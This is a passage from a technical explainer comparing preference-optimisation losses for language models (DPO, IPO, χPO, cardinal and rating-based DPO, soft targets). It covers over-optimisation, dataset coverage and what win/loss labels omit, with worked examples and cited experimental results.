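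The number of passes through the data also matters. During the first pass, each label is new to the model, so on average the labels act like soft targets. Hard targets cause harm when training repeats labels that the model has already fitted. Yet Rafailov and colleagues found that quality often began to fall a quarter of the way through a single pass. Memorised labels cannot explain much of that decline. The likelier cause is that the dataset covers too few of the responses the model could write.

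An example in Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, separates poor coverage from the form of the label. There are four possible responses, and by chance the dataset compares only two of them. Two candidate reward functions fit these comparisons equally well because they differ only on the unseen responses. Suppose training settles on the wrong one:

| Response | True quality | Learned quality | Reference model | DPO, β = 0.1 |
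|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% |
| Poor, in the data | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% |
| Excellent, not in the data | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% |
| Poor, not in the data | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% |

Average true quality falls from 0.30 to 0.03, and the model puts nearly all its probability on a worthless response that no judge has seen. The learned scores for the two responses in the data are exactly right, so perfect graded labels for those responses would not have changed the result.

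In this small case, a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the collapse. At β = 0.5, DPO gives the decent response a 62% probability and the unseen poor one 17%, and average quality rises slightly to 0.33. But Huang and colleagues construct a more complex example in which no value of β works well.

Over-optimisation thus has at least two causes. Win/loss labels don't record how strong a preference is, and the data can have poor coverage. Graded labels address only the first cause. Some researchers have kept win/loss labels and changed the training method to address one or both.

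### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a cure for the runaway lead. It replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The error is zero when *D* is exactly ½. With β = 0.1, training therefore stops once the log ratio has changed by 5, which means the odds of the winner over the loser have grown about 150-fold.

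Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive the formula by maximising the probability of being preferred, whereas Bradley-Terry scores lead to maximising the log-odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, and an improvement from 99% to 99.3% counts as much as one from 50% to 60%. Probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty continues to hold the model near the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and judges always prefer the first, IPO gives the first response 62% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO ends at 100% in both cases.

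IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but with one comparison per pair it still cannot distinguish a narrow win from a decisive one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's single target is too high for close pairs and too low for clear ones. For the pair with a true gap of 0.2, a lead of 0.5 is too large, though far better than an unlimited one. With many judgments of the same pair, the conflicting targets would average to *p* − ½, or 0.05 for a 55% preference.

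The finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a fixed improvement on the reference model's ratio of winner to loser probability. At β = 0.1, that improvement is 5 in log probability. If the reference model gives the loser a log probability more than 5 above the winner's, a model with zero IPO loss still gives the loser the higher probability. Such cases may not be rare, because a difference of 5 is only 0.025 per token in 200-token responses.

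Poor dataset coverage also remains a problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not how far each probability moves. The proof that IPO has a single best solution requires the dataset to cover every response the model can write. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, where the dataset compares only the first two. At β = 0.1, a model that assigns the three responses probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0% has the same loss as one that assigns them 9.93%, 0.07% and 90%.

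Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. The best evidence for it from language models comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who found that IPO over-optimised less than DPO, and hardly at all in the largest model, so a finite target helps in practice even when each pair has only one win/loss label.

### A stronger penalty for drift

Huang and colleagues start from poor coverage. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), keeps the labels and the logistic loss of DPO but measures drift differently. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio *z* = π/π_ref, χPO uses

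$$\varphi(z) = z + \log z$$

For small changes in probability, log *z* and φ(*z*) behave similarly. But when a response becomes 100 times more probable, log *z* is 4.6 and φ(*z*) is 104.6, so a response needs a far higher score under χPO to justify a large increase in probability. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal KL-penalised model can make a response up to about 22,000 times more probable, while the limit under χPO is on the order of 11 times. χPO also clips the lead at a set maximum, beyond which the slope is zero.

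The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of *z* over the new model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that this divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the language model moves away from the responses in the data. The KL divergence gives no such limit, because it can stay small while a few rare responses become far more probable.

In the four-response example, with the same wrong reward function and β = 0.1, χPO assigns 72% probability to the decent response and 26% to the unseen poor one. Average true quality is 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the reference model and 0.03 for DPO. χPO cannot detect that the learned score is wrong, but it shifts less probability in response to that score than DPO does.

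Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. For any comparison model π*, the average true quality of the trained model falls short by at most an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons and *C* measures how well the reference model covers the comparison model. If the comparison model always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, *C* is 100, and matching it takes 100 times as much data as matching the reference model. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce, which can make it worthless.

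The χPO guarantee has several conditions:

- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The responses in the dataset come from the reference model.
- The language model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution.
- The implicit rewards are bounded.

The best choice of β also depends on *C*, which developers do not know, and the guarantee is weaker when β is chosen without knowing *C*. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that if this assumption is dropped and preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best model.

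They compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are average win rates over three runs against a fixed baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
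| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. DPO gets worse with each extra pass, as expected from the hard-target argument, and collapses when β is small. χPO is much more stable, though it still loses 8 points between the second and fourth pass at β = 0.05. Its main advantage in this test is that poor settings do less harm. The experiment used one small model and one task, and Huang and colleagues call it preliminary.

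### Lucky wins and unlucky losses

Many developers train on responses that other models wrote, which breaks a condition of the χPO guarantee. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) studies this situation and distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that is rare in the data wins by luck and becomes too probable. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data loses by luck and becomes less probable, so training makes an initially good model worse.

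They prove that DPO, IPO and χPO can all suffer from both types of reward hacking, though in some cases the results for χPO and IPO require β to be below a limit. The proofs use three possible responses with true scores between 0 and 1. In the worst cases, the trained model scores below the best available model by more than 0.15 points for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II, with a probability of at least 10% whatever the size of the dataset. The 10% comes from a response expected to appear once in the dataset. It has at least a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and then a 27% chance of beating a response that is one point better.

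These proofs keep the model's parameters within fixed bounds, so they do not depend on leads that grow without limit. A single misleading result on a rare response is enough to push the model too far. Graded labels have a clear potential advantage here, because an accurate score would be low for a poor response that won by luck. The proofs are also a reason not to rely on a finite target or a stronger drift penalty alone.

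Rashidinejad and Tian propose a two-part method. They counter Type I by training against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, with an added term that favours variety in the responses. This part is guaranteed to compete with the best model that the data cover well. They counter Type II with dynamic labels, which start as wins and losses and change during training. The slope for a label with value *l* is σ(*D*) − *l*, so moving the label from 1 towards the model's current prediction weakens its effect. The updates are meant to do this for untrustworthy pairs. In effect, training turns some hard targets into soft ones without new judgments.

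Across several settings, the combined method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares responses. It maintained or improved performance on tasks such as mathematics. These gains come from both parts of the method together, so they do not show how much the dynamic labels contribute. Higher final scores are also weaker evidence about over-optimisation than measurements of quality throughout training.

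### Agreement between models

In February 2026, Barla and colleagues introduced their method of combining DPO models trained on separate parts of the data. It has a guarantee that does not require knowing which model wrote the responses. Besides splitting the data, it changes DPO in two ways:

- **In training,** it adds a positive amount to *D* inside the loss, so that a smaller lead is enough to fit each label.
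- **In generation,** it gives each candidate response roughly the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales.

Taking the lowest probability guards against lucky wins. If a poor response wins one comparison by chance, that comparison is in only one part of the data. Three models might give the response probabilities of 5%, 0.2% and 0.1%, and the combination would start from 0.1%. In the theory, the adjustment to *D* has the same effect as adding two imaginary losses to each response's record against its opponent. A response that won its only comparison counts as having won one in three, and one that won 10 out of 10 counts as having won 10 out of 12. This removes the hard target, although every label is still a win or a loss. In practice, the researchers tuned the size of the adjustment by experiment and found that it made little difference.

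Like the guarantee for χPO, this one depends on how well the data cover the comparison model, not on the worst-covered alternative. It also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Its main restriction is that it applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses in which the model learns each entry separately, and it requires more data as the table grows. Barla and colleagues say that finding a guarantee that covers general language models and unknown data sources is an open problem.

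Their experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes and then fell sharply. With two or three models in the combination, the new method's win rate rose and then levelled off. At each method's best point, it also beat χPO and a version of DPO with an extra term that raises the winners' probability:

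| Starting model | Barla and colleagues | χPO | DPO with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The comparison favors the new method because neither competing method's guarantee holds for this dataset. Combining more models eventually reduced quality because each model had less data to learn from.

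The method takes more compute to run than DPO because several models must score each token, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further. The faster version used in the main experiments also combines probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the rule in the proof. Even so, the levelling-off is direct evidence that developers can largely prevent over-optimisation in this setting while training only on win/loss labels.

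## What does a win/loss label leave out?

A win/loss label leaves out how much better the winner is and whether either response is any good. In economists' terms, the label is ordinal because it gives only the order of the two responses, while a score gap is cardinal because it gives the size of the difference. Methods that hold a model near its starting point can stop quality from falling, but they can't supply the information missing from the labels.

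### Two models and two prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training algorithm using only win/loss labels can always select the model its developer would most prefer. The proof requires only two candidate models that differ on two prompts.

Suppose the first prompt is a medical question, and Model A gives safe advice while Model B gives dangerous advice. The second prompt is a request for a short note, and Model A makes a spelling mistake while Model B makes none. A developer building a health assistant prefers Model A overall, while one building a proofreading tool, whose users rarely ask about medicine, prefers Model B.

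Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their win/loss labels are identical, however many they collect. An algorithm given these labels must return the same model to both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

Scores would distinguish the two cases. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, Model A's medical correction is worth 100 points, and Model B's improvements in spelling and style on two other prompts are worth 0.2 each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but Model A is better by 99.6 points in total.

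The theorem is about what an algorithm can guarantee, not how often real training picks the wrong model. An algorithm could also guess from a prompt's text that medical advice matters more than spelling. That guess would usually be right, but it would rely on information that isn't in the labels.

### When the missing strength matters

Sometimes a developer needs to know only which responses are better, not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use, the ambiguity is harmless. A complete ranking of the responses to one prompt fits countless sets of scores, but they all put the same response at the top. A model that could give the best response to every prompt would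 therefore need only rankings.

Real training involves tradeoffs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore improved the fit to some preferences while worsening the fit to others, and the win/loss labels didn't indicate which ones mattered. A higher loss on one pair doesn't prove that the model's own answer got worse.

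The KL penalty also creates a trade-off, because how far the model should move from the reference model depends on the size of each score gap as well as its sign. DPO doesn't account for size at the start of training, when the spelling pair and the medical pair have the same weight.

### Why Bradley-Terry does not supply it

Repeated win/loss labels can already reveal the score gap if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, with enough comparisons by one person, training would recover that person's scores and pick the best response.

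Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose a response doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs have win frequencies near 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a very large gap in score. Win frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better, and they can often tell easily even when the difference is trivial.

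Agreement between annotators does hold some useful information, however. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Using agreement among the four as a sign of preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But RewardBench 2 measures how well a reward model identifies good responses, not whether it gives medical safety more weight than spelling.

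Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so they can't supply win frequencies. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a reward model then has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising across comparisons. For a rare kind of error, it has few relevant comparisons to generalise from.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry on statistical grounds. They collected direct estimates of preference strength and found that these cluster more tightly around the centre, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence because the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function for the randomness in repeated judgments of one pair and doesn't predict how score gaps vary from pair to pair.

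### When the labels come from many people

Pooling labels from different people can also hide which response has the higher average score, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% of users prefer response A by 2 Bradley-Terry points and 30% prefer response B by 8. Users in the larger group choose A 88% of the time, and users in the smaller group almost never do, so A wins about 62% of comparisons. A would win just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.48 points, but the average gap in the mixed population is 1 point in favour of B.

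More comparisons from new users would not help, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large score differences. Raising the minority's preference from 8 points to 20 would hardly change A's win rate, but it would change which response has the higher average score.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. If utilities run from 0 to 1, and users pick the better of two responses 99.3% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, then any method that relies on one win/loss comparison per user has a distortion of at least 2.5 on some population. Users in that population get, on average, at most about 40% of the utility they could have had. Under a KL limit, reward-model training and DPO can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially as users' choices become more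 consistent.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that the preferences belong to a single developer. Score gaps could also help with a mixed population, but only if a point means the same for every user.

### Strength without numbers

A judge can convey how strong a preference is without giving a number. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), GPT-4.1 reads two complete preference pairs and decides which preference is stronger. In the two-prompt example, one such judgment would determine whether the medical correction outweighs the spelling correction.

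With three prompts, we can know that the medical correction is the largest improvement without knowing whether the two smaller ones add up to more. A rich enough set of rankings does determine this. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, ordering preferences by strength determines the scores, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Their method learns from such orderings, and in simulations it needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry training to perform equally well.

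The impossibility theorem therefore supports collecting preference strength in some form, such as continuous scores. How the judge is asked about strength still matters. The instructions to GPT-4.1 define a strong preference as one where the winner is "clearly better", but a response can be very clearly better even if it only corrects a spelling mistake.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose the better response in each pair and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though no one actually paid. An improvement worth $5 should be worth five $1 improvements, whereas the difference between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale need not equal the difference between 4 and 5. Some labelers instead gave the value as a multiple of a reference improvement.

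Five labelers produced more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. The labelers reported that stating an amount made each pair take roughly 6 to 10% longer. The researchers divided each labeler's figures by that person's standard deviation so that a labeler who gave large figures would not dominate. Agreement between labelers was about 67% on a small shared set.

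When two models were asked for common data structures in computing, one gave a proper list and the other returned only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. The labeler scored the difference in quality at 6.34. Two adequate answers to a question about the phrase "nuclear family" differed by 0.13.

To train on these values, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the DPO loss with (*D* − *w*)², where *D* is the winner's lead in implicit reward and *w* is the stated value. They call the method cardinal DPO, or CDPO. It resembles IPO but sets a separate target for each pair, where IPO uses ½ for all of them. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to *D* is −2*w*, so the loss is about 49 times as steep for the data-structures pair as for the nuclear-family pair.

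They also prove a counterpart to the impossibility theorem. A reward model trained on payment values leads to the most preferred model if the values are accurate and cover every prompt and every pair of responses, though no real dataset comes close to covering them all.

### Three experiments

To test the central claim, the first experiment had labelers judge three prompts, give payment values for each, and choose between two imaginary models that differed only on those prompts. The researchers used each method to choose a mixture of the two models from the prompt-level labels, and counted the method as correct if the mixture put more weight on the model the labeler had chosen. CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%.

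The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was correct in 44 of these and DPO in 16. The counts overlap because either choice counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent, which implies 12 ties. Without the ties, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. The result is good evidence that stated values help predict a person's overall choice. However, the experiment involved no language-model training, and the researchers expanded this version of it after a pilot gave promising results.

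In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model's scores in place of human judgments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs from UltraFeedback, using the exact score gaps for CDPO and only the winners for DPO. CDPO increased the average reward over the starting model's by about 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The two methods fitted pairs with small gaps about equally well, and CDPO's advantage came from pairs with larger gaps.

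This is a best case for graded labels because the same reward model supplied perfectly consistent scores and then evaluated the results. The comparison also matches the methods by training step rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't show which one gained more for the same movement away from the reference model.

The third experiment used the human payment values and the same training recipe. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model favoured the preferred response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

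| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got no more pairs right than DPO overall, but it did better on important pairs and worse on style. This fits the theory, because DPO gives a polished sentence the same weight as a corrected error, so we would expect it to do better on style.

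However, both methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers give no error bars for this experiment. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a lead of 2.1 points is about 10 prompts, which could be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65.0% of pairs and DPO in 50.0%. At β = 0.25, both favoured it in only 34.0%. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

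### Two good responses or two bad ones

A win/loss label also leaves out absolute quality, since it is the same for two good responses as for two poor ones. Viano and colleagues point out that without this information, developers can't interpret what happens in training. If the winning response becomes less probable, that is a bad sign when the response was excellent, but may be a good one when it was only the better of two poor responses.

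DPO widens the winner's lead in either case, and training can come to do this mainly by lowering the loser's probability, even when the loser is a good response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces this to the logarithm in the loss, which is steepest at small probabilities. If the winner is 10 times as probable as the loser, taking a small amount of probability from the loser lowers the loss about 10 times as much as giving that amount to the winner.

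Researchers disagree about how much absolute quality matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the winning responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the losing responses is often less important. On this view, DPO would learn little from a pair of poor responses.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference pairs can improve a model even when both responses come from weaker models. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. They then used the remaining pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already stronger than any of the models that wrote them. Training it to imitate the winning responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

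They then trained another 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It matched Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same point but was trained on responses from much larger models, judged by GPT-4o.

The two positions partly agree, because Geng and colleagues also found that winning responses must not be much worse than those of the model being trained. Above that threshold, the size of the quality difference mattered most. If so, absolute scores would be useful mainly for discarding very poor pairs, and score gaps for choosing among the rest.

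### What accurate score gaps can guarantee

Win/loss labels give especially little information about the size of large quality gaps. When one response is far better, it wins nearly every time, so a gap of 8 produces almost the same labels as a gap of 10. The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences.

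| True gap | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 95% | about 90 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

If judges instead rated the gap directly, with random errors of standard deviation 1, four ratings would be enough for a gap of any size.

Viano and colleagues prove a version of this advantage for training. One of their two main methods, ML-RDPO, fits the wins and the rated gaps together. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, its quality falls short of the ideal model's by at most

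$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{e^{R}R^{2},\; R^{2}+V\}}{N}}$$

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *V* is the variance of the errors in the rated gaps, *N* is the number of pairs, and *C* measures how badly the data cover the worst-covered model that training could produce. With *R* = 10 and *V* = 1, the first term in the braces is about 2.2 million and the second is 101. The guarantees for every known method that uses wins alone depend exponentially on the reward range, and accurate ratings remove that dependence. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that methods limited to a fixed set of win/loss labels cannot avoid the exponential dependence.

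The factor *C* remains, so better labels don't make up for responses missing from the dataset. Adding a chi-squared penalty like the one in χPO can replace *C* with a smaller quantity, but Viano and colleagues found that this could make training numerically unstable.

The guarantee for ML-RDPO assumes that errors in the ratings are random and average out to zero. A judge who consistently overrates long answers would break that assumption. The other method, RDPO, adds the rated gaps to the reward and makes no assumption about the errors. Its guarantee is as good as the better of the ratings or the wins, but only if the developer sets the weight on the ratings to match their accuracy, which is usually unknown.

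Experiments support this condition. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO quickly got worse with a heavy weight on the ratings but was almost unaffected with a moderate one. Even with the original ratings, RDPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 23.4% at the best of five weights but lowered it to 11.7% at the worst, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

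The researchers used that best weight to compare RDPO with eight other methods on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. On SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, it won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model. These results are better than those of methods that use only wins or only ratings, but the researchers chose the weight on AlpacaEval, which favours RDPO in that part of the comparison.

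RDPO and ML-RDPO use only the difference between two ratings, so they treat a pair rated 9 and 8 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1. They capture how strongly one response is preferred, which a win/loss label omits, but not how good either response is. Viano and colleagues leave the full use of individual ratings to future work.

### A wrong target and too much pressure

Leaving out preference strength causes a different failure from over-optimisation. Without strength, the training target itself is wrong, so a developer who needs the health assistant and gets Model B has the wrong model after even light training. Over-optimisation comes from training too far towards an imperfect target, and it can happen even when the target is as good as the available labels allow. On a curve of quality against KL divergence, a wrong target would tend to make the early gains smaller, while over-optimisation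 makes quality fall later.

A win/loss label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, so training can over-optimise a small difference by continuing to widen the model's preference. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model went from an average of 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they trained on pairs with equal numbers of headings, the average was 6.1. The labels didn't record that three headings were only slightly better than two. A small score gap would have given training a finite target, so it could have stopped sooner.

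In ordinary training, this is likely to happen with style. Headings, length and a confident tone are easy to change, and win/loss labels give them as much weight as corrections of fact. Changing them moves the model away from its reference without improving quality much. Whitfill and Slocum's results on style fit this explanation, but they compared finished models and did not measure whether quality under DPO had peaked and then declined.

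In other cases the two failures are unrelated, such as when a model starts producing a poor response that nobody rated. In the headings experiment also, a judge who had read only responses with two or three headings would have had no chance to record that 81 is too many.

Graded labels can also strengthen a bias. A labeler who would pay $5 for a flattering answer and $1 for a corrected fact sets a target for flattery that is five times as large, whereas win/loss labels would weight the two equally.

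## How can training use graded scores?

A score gap can enter the training loss in several ways, only some of which give training a stopping point. To compare them, suppose a judge scores two responses, giving the winner 0.8 and the loser 0.6, so the score gap, *m*, is 0.2. *D* is again the winner's lead in implicit reward, and β is 0.1 unless stated otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume one point of score equals one Bradley-Terry point, so a gap of 0.2 means 55% of judges would prefer the winner.

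Collecting scores does not by itself change the loss. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses continuous scores from an LLM judge to choose and sort training pairs, but its stated loss is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(*D*), which keeps falling as *D* grows. Meta also discarded information when it trained Llama 3, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Meta's annotators chose among four strengths of preference, but training treated the top two as the same and left out pairs with the other two.

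### Subtracting the gap

An offset is the simplest way to put the gap into the loss. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on an earlier Meta model, describes a reward model trained with

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where *m* is larger for stronger preferences. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

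Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to DPO. In its simplest form, their loss is

$$-\log \sigma(D - \alpha m)$$

The constant α sets the size of the offset, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Any increasing function of *m* can replace *m* in the offset. If we add a certain kind of random noise to both implicit rewards, σ(*D* − α*m*) is the probability that the winner still leads by more than α*m*. Training raises this probability towards 1, which it can reach only at an infinite lead.

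For the example pair with α = 1, the slope of the loss is σ(*D* − 0.2) − 1. At the start of training it is −0.55, compared with −0.50 for DPO, so the offset makes training push harder on this pair. The slope is negative at every finite lead. If training could change *D* freely in small steps proportional to the slope, a long run would leave the lead about 0.2 higher than DPO would.

The offset does separate narrow wins from decisive ones. Under the same simplification, a pair with a score gap of 3 would end up with a lead about 2.8 larger than the example pair's, whereas DPO would give both pairs the same lead. But the offset only determines how much larger one lead should be than another. It sets no upper limit on either, so both keep growing.

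In 2026, Viano and colleagues arrived at the same type of loss from a different starting point. Their Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the judge's rating to the reward in the KL-penalised objective, which leads to

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(D - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, m\right)$$

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. With the paper's values of 0.1 for both β and β₁, the offset for the example pair is again 0.2.

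If many judges compared the two responses, their disagreement would give RDPO a finite minimum, as it does for DPO. The wins and the ratings would each contribute 0.2, so the minimum would be at *D* = 0.4. Adding the ratings therefore raises the lead at which training stops.

The proof for RDPO assumes that *D* minus the offset stays within a fixed range. Viano and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the loss for leaving that range, which improved results on two of their models. A steep enough penalty creates a stopping point, but its position depends on the chosen range as well as the ratings.

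The paper compares its methods with MaPPO, a 2025 method that multiplies the loser's term in DPO by the rating gap. In the example, the loser's log ratio would count a fifth as much as the winner's. Making the loser less probable would still always lower the loss, so MaPPO has no stopping point either.

### Setting a probability to match

A soft target gives training a finite lead to aim for. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, convert the score gap into a preference probability and train the model to match it:

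$$p = \sigma(\gamma m), \qquad \text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(D) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-D)$$

The slope is again σ(*D*) − *p*, so the loss is smallest when *D* = γ*m*, which is 0.2 for the example pair with γ = 1. The same loss can also train an ordinary reward model if *D* is replaced by the gap between the model's two scores.

The scaling constant γ describes how reliably judges pick the better response. At γ = 0 they choose at random, and every target is 50%. As γ grows, every target approaches 100% and the method turns back into training on win/loss labels. Kim and colleagues chose γ by checking accuracy on validation data.

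A soft target only weakly opposes a lead that is already too large. For the example pair, the slope above the target never exceeds 0.45, however large *D* gets. If other pairs reward the same change in behaviour, their combined effect can keep the lead above its target.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also starts from a preference probability but uses it differently. In the DPO loss, it replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities:

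$$\pi(y_w \mid x)^{p}\;\pi(y_l \mid x)^{1-p}$$

It does the reverse for the loser, and treats the reference model's probabilities in the same way. The result simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma\big((2p - 1)\,D\big)$$

For the example pair, 2*p* − 1 is about 0.1, and the slope starts at −0.05, the same as for the soft target. The label therefore makes training gentler at first, but the slope never reaches zero, so training has no stopping point.

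The two methods treat ties (*p* = 50%) differently. Geometric averaging makes the slope zero everywhere, so the pair has no effect on training. With the soft target, training moves *D* back towards zero if the model favours one of the responses.

Geometric averaging can push a close pair further than DPO does, because its slope shrinks slowly. For the example pair, its slope is steeper than DPO's beyond a lead of about 3. If training could change *D* freely, geometric averaging would take about 8 times as many steps as DPO to reach a lead of 1, but DPO would take about 80 times as many steps as geometric averaging to reach a lead of 10. In a short run, geometric averaging therefore pushes close pairs less than DPO does, though the paper also recommends a larger β than for DPO, which offsets some of this difference.

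The paper's argument against ordinary soft targets rests partly on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. The reward changes linearly across them, and the training data have two peaks, one of them where rewards are low. A model trained with soft targets learned the preferences accurately, yet its most probable response stayed in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to responses with higher rewards.

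This is a drawback for a developer who wants the most probable response to be the best one. But the model with soft targets had reached the right solution for the KL penalty used in the test, where β was effectively 1. A smaller β would have moved it further towards high rewards while keeping the target finite.

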